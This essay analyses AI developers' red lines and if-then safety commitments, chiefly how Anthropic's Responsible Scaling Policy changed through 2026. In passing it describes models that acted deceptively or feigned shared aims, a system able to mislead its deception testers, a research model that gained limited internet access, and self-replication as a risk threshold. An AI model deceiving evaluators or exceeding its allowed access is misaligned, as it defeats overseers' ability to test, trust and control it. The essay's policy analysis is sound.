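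By September the company had changed its policy, including the research threshold. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition. Staff who had used the model did not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior ones, and the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic no longer ran its automated research tests, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Tests by METR were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. But much of the evidence was staff impressions and internal figures, many of which Anthropic did not publish because it considered them sensitive.

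The evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could help people make weapons was hard to interpret. Anthropic treated the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, though it said that it was hard to be fully confident either way. It judged that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four. In another exercise, biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and the graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'. Anthropic put more weight on the model's weaknesses, including a shortage of original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. That reading is defensible, but a more cautious company could have concluded from the same results that the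 model had crossed the threshold.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its next model. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI has said reaches that level. OpenAI added stricter isolation and monitoring. The evidence was probably easier to interpret than in biology, because testers can run an exploit and see whether it works.

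Outsiders do not always accept these determinations. In November the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's account of its next model, Mythos 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and used the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for the section on automated research.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers about thresholds. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

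The interviewees were split over whether red lines would help. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response if crossed, so the disagreement was about thresholds in general rather than outright bans. Even supporters saw problems. One researcher at a leading company called verification "a nightmare", and a former company researcher said that lines set too early could hold back useful work, while lines set too late would be useless.

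The objection most relevant to measurement came from a forecasting researcher, who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people fear. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model can reach it without being able to run a research programme. Anthropic's experience supports this. After its models passed the concrete research tests, the company fell back on a broader question that is closer to the danger but much harder to answer. It reworded that question in April 2026 to clarify that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not its researchers' productivity.

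Field and colleagues report that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reporting on how far AI has automated research. Only five clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, though they often raised it unprompted. A company can report its measurements before anyone agrees on what level is dangerous, but reporting doesn't settle what to do about them. The study was small, and its participants were not a random sample. One author alone devised the categories, and Claude helped sort the answers into them.

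### Bans on conduct and bans on capabilities

Some fixed red lines are easier to check because nobody has to estimate what a model could do for its most skilful users. If a treaty forbids giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, an inspector needs to know how the launch system works and who controls it. For a ban on social scoring, the evidence is what an agency did with people's data. Governments may still hide this information or refuse to let inspectors in.

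A ban on a capability is harder to check, and most of the Beijing scientists' red lines, three in all, are bans of this kind. Deciding whether a model "substantially" increases someone's ability to design weapons requires much the same comparison as Karnofsky's tripwire. The line on deception is the hardest to check, because a system that could consistently mislead its testers might well appear honest when tested for deception.

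Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is also less of a problem under an if-then commitment, as long as the safeguards exist. Anthropic can treat a model as past the lower weapons threshold and keep the protections on without settling whether it has actually crossed it. Under a fixed ban on the capability, a regulator with the same uncertainty must either forbid a model that may be harmless or permit one that may be illegal. If the safeguards don't exist, this advantage is lost, and a company facing a pause has a strong reason to decide that its model falls below the threshold.

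### Yellow lines and conditions already met

One response to uncertainty about when a red line has been reached is to act earlier, at a yellow line. *Towards AI-45° Law*, a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes this. Its title refers to a graph on which capability and safety should rise together along a diagonal, with the red lines where capability is far ahead of safety. The paper doesn't say where to draw the yellow line, and calls for scientific consensus on that. An early line is easier to test for because the tasks are easier, but once models have passed it, developers still need a way to tell how far the models are from the red line. Anthropic has been in roughly that position with its weapons tests since May 2025.

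Under a more radical proposal, for "retroactive if-then commitments", companies would behave as though they had written their conditions some years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have said that development should pause if a model acted deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, so on this argument the warnings have already come, and companies should pause until safety researchers agree on remedies and the remedies are in place.

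The weakness of the argument is that its author drew up the list already knowing what had happened. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees, at a leading AI company, gave the opposite warning, that reaching a threshold set today may turn out to be "not that big of a deal". But people also get used to things that would once have alarmed them, and a condition written in advance makes that easier to notice. Companies can still revise such conditions. Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, nearly two months after clarifying the one for research, and published marked-up copies of the policy so that readers could compare the wording.

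## Flexibility and credibility when a commitment becomes costly

In an invented example, a company has promised to pause if one of its models passes a certain threshold, and everyone agrees that one has. Pausing would cost the company 10, and breaking the promise would cost it 6 in lost staff, customers and goodwill, so a company that looks only at costs would break it. If a new fine raised the cost of breaking the promise to 15, the company would pause.

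Test results are usually open to argument, though, so the company may also be able to deny that the model has passed the threshold. It would lose something by doing so, because employees may object and outsiders may find out. If it would lose only 3, it denies, and a fine ten times as large would make no difference. If it would lose 12, it does better to pause. But suppose someone then makes the promise stricter, so that the company would lose 14 by keeping it. Denial again brings the smallest loss, so the stricter promise has given the company a reason to dispute the test results.

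| Cost of keeping the promise | Cost of breaking it | Cost of denying the condition | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Denial impossible | Break it |
| 10 | 15 | Denial impossible | Keep it |
| 10 | 15 | 3 | Deny |
| 10 | 15 | 12 | Keep it |
| 14 | 15 | 12 | Deny |

The example leaves out people who would pause despite the loss because they thought it was right. It also leaves out that any company that wrote its own promise can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

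### How Anthropic's promise changed

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how the policy's escape clause widened. The 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the policy said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

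Other parts of the policy loosened too, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards, because it decided that the level it had first chosen did not justify them. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month in which it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible. The reason is plausible, but the change also made the commitment easier to meet just as it took effect.

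Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general pause commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened, so it dropped the commitment before any competitor had forced it to.

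The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are nearly the same for the lower weapons threshold, because Anthropic already had the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. They differ most at the threshold for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, full logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, a better search for jailbreaks, and published reports on all of these.

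Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists nonbinding public goals against which the company grades itself. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

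Two promises to delay remain in an appendix to version 3.4, which has been in force since 8 July 2026. Both concern models that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and its own protections are worse than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

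### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Karnofsky, who works for Anthropic and had pushed for the change since February 2025, published a long defence of it on the day the new version appeared. He argued that the old policy had design flaws, not that catastrophic risk had become high or that hopes of regulation had just collapsed.

One flaw in Anthropic's policy closely matches the invented example. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds for weapons or automated research, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky thought this could do the company extreme damage and bring the public little benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, though he has an obvious interest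 in believing that. His account of the pressure is more persuasive because it is awkward for an employee to admit.

Karnofsky also thought that the security goals at those levels, which people understood to require protecting the weights from state-backed thieves, were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. The research organisation RAND had described its own highest standard for securing weights as "currently not possible". With goals this remote, staff could gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

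He also does not think Anthropic would achieve much by pausing alone. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity. When a developer can prove neither safety nor danger, a pause would look like a false alarm and would probably help rivals recruit and raise money. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He says a lone pause might still be right one day, but he cannot specify the circumstances well enough to promise one.

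Karnofsky credits the old policy with one success, Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. These depend on classifiers, separate systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Researchers prioritised the work largely because the RSP required it. Many other departments then had to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and decide who should be exempt. He doubts that Anthropic would have managed this without something very like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

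He concludes from this that a commitment drives work best when its goal is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. He thinks the threat of a pause mattered less than the embarrassment of missing a goal that everyone in the company knew its leaders had endorsed.

The Roadmap is the test of that claim, and the early results are encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. But a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to reach, and this goal did not require Anthropic to give up a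 product or delay a model.

### Can a company commit itself to a policy it can rewrite?

Many critics saw a more basic problem than the design. They argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change its promise whenever its leaders no longer like it. One critic reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Another said that people had based career decisions on the pause commitment. The critics said that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when its competitors did, it should have written that down.

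Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says his own theory always depended on regulation. His Carnegie paper supports this, since it suggested an escape clause and said that voluntary commitments would not be enough. The paper offers less support for Anthropic, whose 2023 escape clause was far narrower than the one he suggested a year later.

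He also rejects the charge that the company can revise the policy at any time, since this revision took a year of effort. That is evidence of some friction, but the friction was internal. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and no regulator has to consent.

Karnofsky treats the lack of political will for regulation mostly as a fact that Anthropic must work around. The critics also replied that a leading AI company helps create that will, and that Anthropic should have been raising the alarm if competition was forcing it to abandon a safety measure. Williams and Freund make the point more mildly, writing that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic be pushing harder for strong regulation.

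They disliked the rewrite at first and came to see it more favourably, though their overall verdict is mixed. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and offered something else. They prefer the last option, partly because the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They had also always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

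They worry that a Risk Report will not attract the attention a pause would have, even if it concludes that the risk is unacceptable. They also worry that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. They suggest Anthropic could have made firmer commitments without giving up much, by guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals or requiring the board to approve the deployment of very capable models.

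An honest policy is better than a promise nobody means to keep. But even a doubtful promise gave employees and outsiders a definite standard to hold the company to. The wording in version 3.4, "we would strongly consider pausing", does not give them one.

### A threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic's policy was soon tested on its automated research threshold, which is crossed if the rate of progress doubles or is expected to double. In August 2026 the company reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the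 unpublished version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not attribute the crossing to any current model.

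According to Karnofsky, if Anthropic had declared under its old policy that a model had crossed the comparable threshold, it would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally. Under the new policy, he says, such a declaration meant security projects, logging, tests and externally reviewed reports. This fits his prediction that a company will be more honest about risk when the consequences of honesty are less burdensome. Anthropic had made its commitment easier to keep, so it had less reason to deny that a model had crossed the threshold.

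The admission is ambiguous evidence, however, because American law penalises companies that mislead investors in a prospectus, and this may have done more than the safety policy to prompt it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders also cannot check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic has kept some of them confidential. An admission is also less valuable to the public when it requires less of the company.

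### Slowing down without a trigger

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since giving up its promise to pause. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. The company's October prospectus for investors was more guarded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

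By the end of November, Anthropic had gone somewhat further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

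OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Because the pause responded to an incident, it looks like a decision made on the spot rather than the result of a published capability threshold. Both cases suggest that companies will accept short delays that no if-then commitment requires. The companies also decide how long those delays last.

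Amodei also announced a standing rule that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe course was to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the slower speed in the comparison from 50 to 85.

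Häggström is right that two weeks is very little. But the rule's condition is easier to recognise than that of the old pause commitment. Anthropic knows when it has finished training a model, and although it could argue about whether the model "advances the frontier", it does not have to estimate what a terrorist might do with it. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Doing so while a competitor was ahead would be a stronger test of the company's commitment.

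### What law adds

Laws can penalize a company for breaking a promise and stop it from changing the terms. California's SB 53 does little to prevent such changes. It builds on frameworks that companies had already written for themselves, and requires frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but developers still choose most of the contents. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, and the law did not prevent it from removing the pause commitment from its RSP. Karnofsky thinks no jurisdiction has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions.

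He also observes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. This was a reason to start with voluntary commitments, but it also means that legislators have less to copy when the leading companies give up their most demanding promises.

Amodei now wants American law to go further, with compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI self-improvement and a managed pace of development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should mostly be free to set stricter rules, and that a company which obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, agrees with both points. Liability would give companies a financial reason to be careful even about dangers that regulators had not foreseen.

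The European Union has used a fixed red line for one narrow purpose. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The companies that sell these apps did not write the rule and cannot revise it, and none of them may keep selling an app because a competitor does. Regulators also have an easier job than Anthropic's testers because they can check an app's purpose and output.

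But the ban barely affects the largest AI companies, whose business does not depend on such apps. A ban on recursive self-improvement would affect them far more. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that its core plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A government that drew a red line there would have to enforce it against companies that could gain a great deal by disputing where the line falls or getting it moved.
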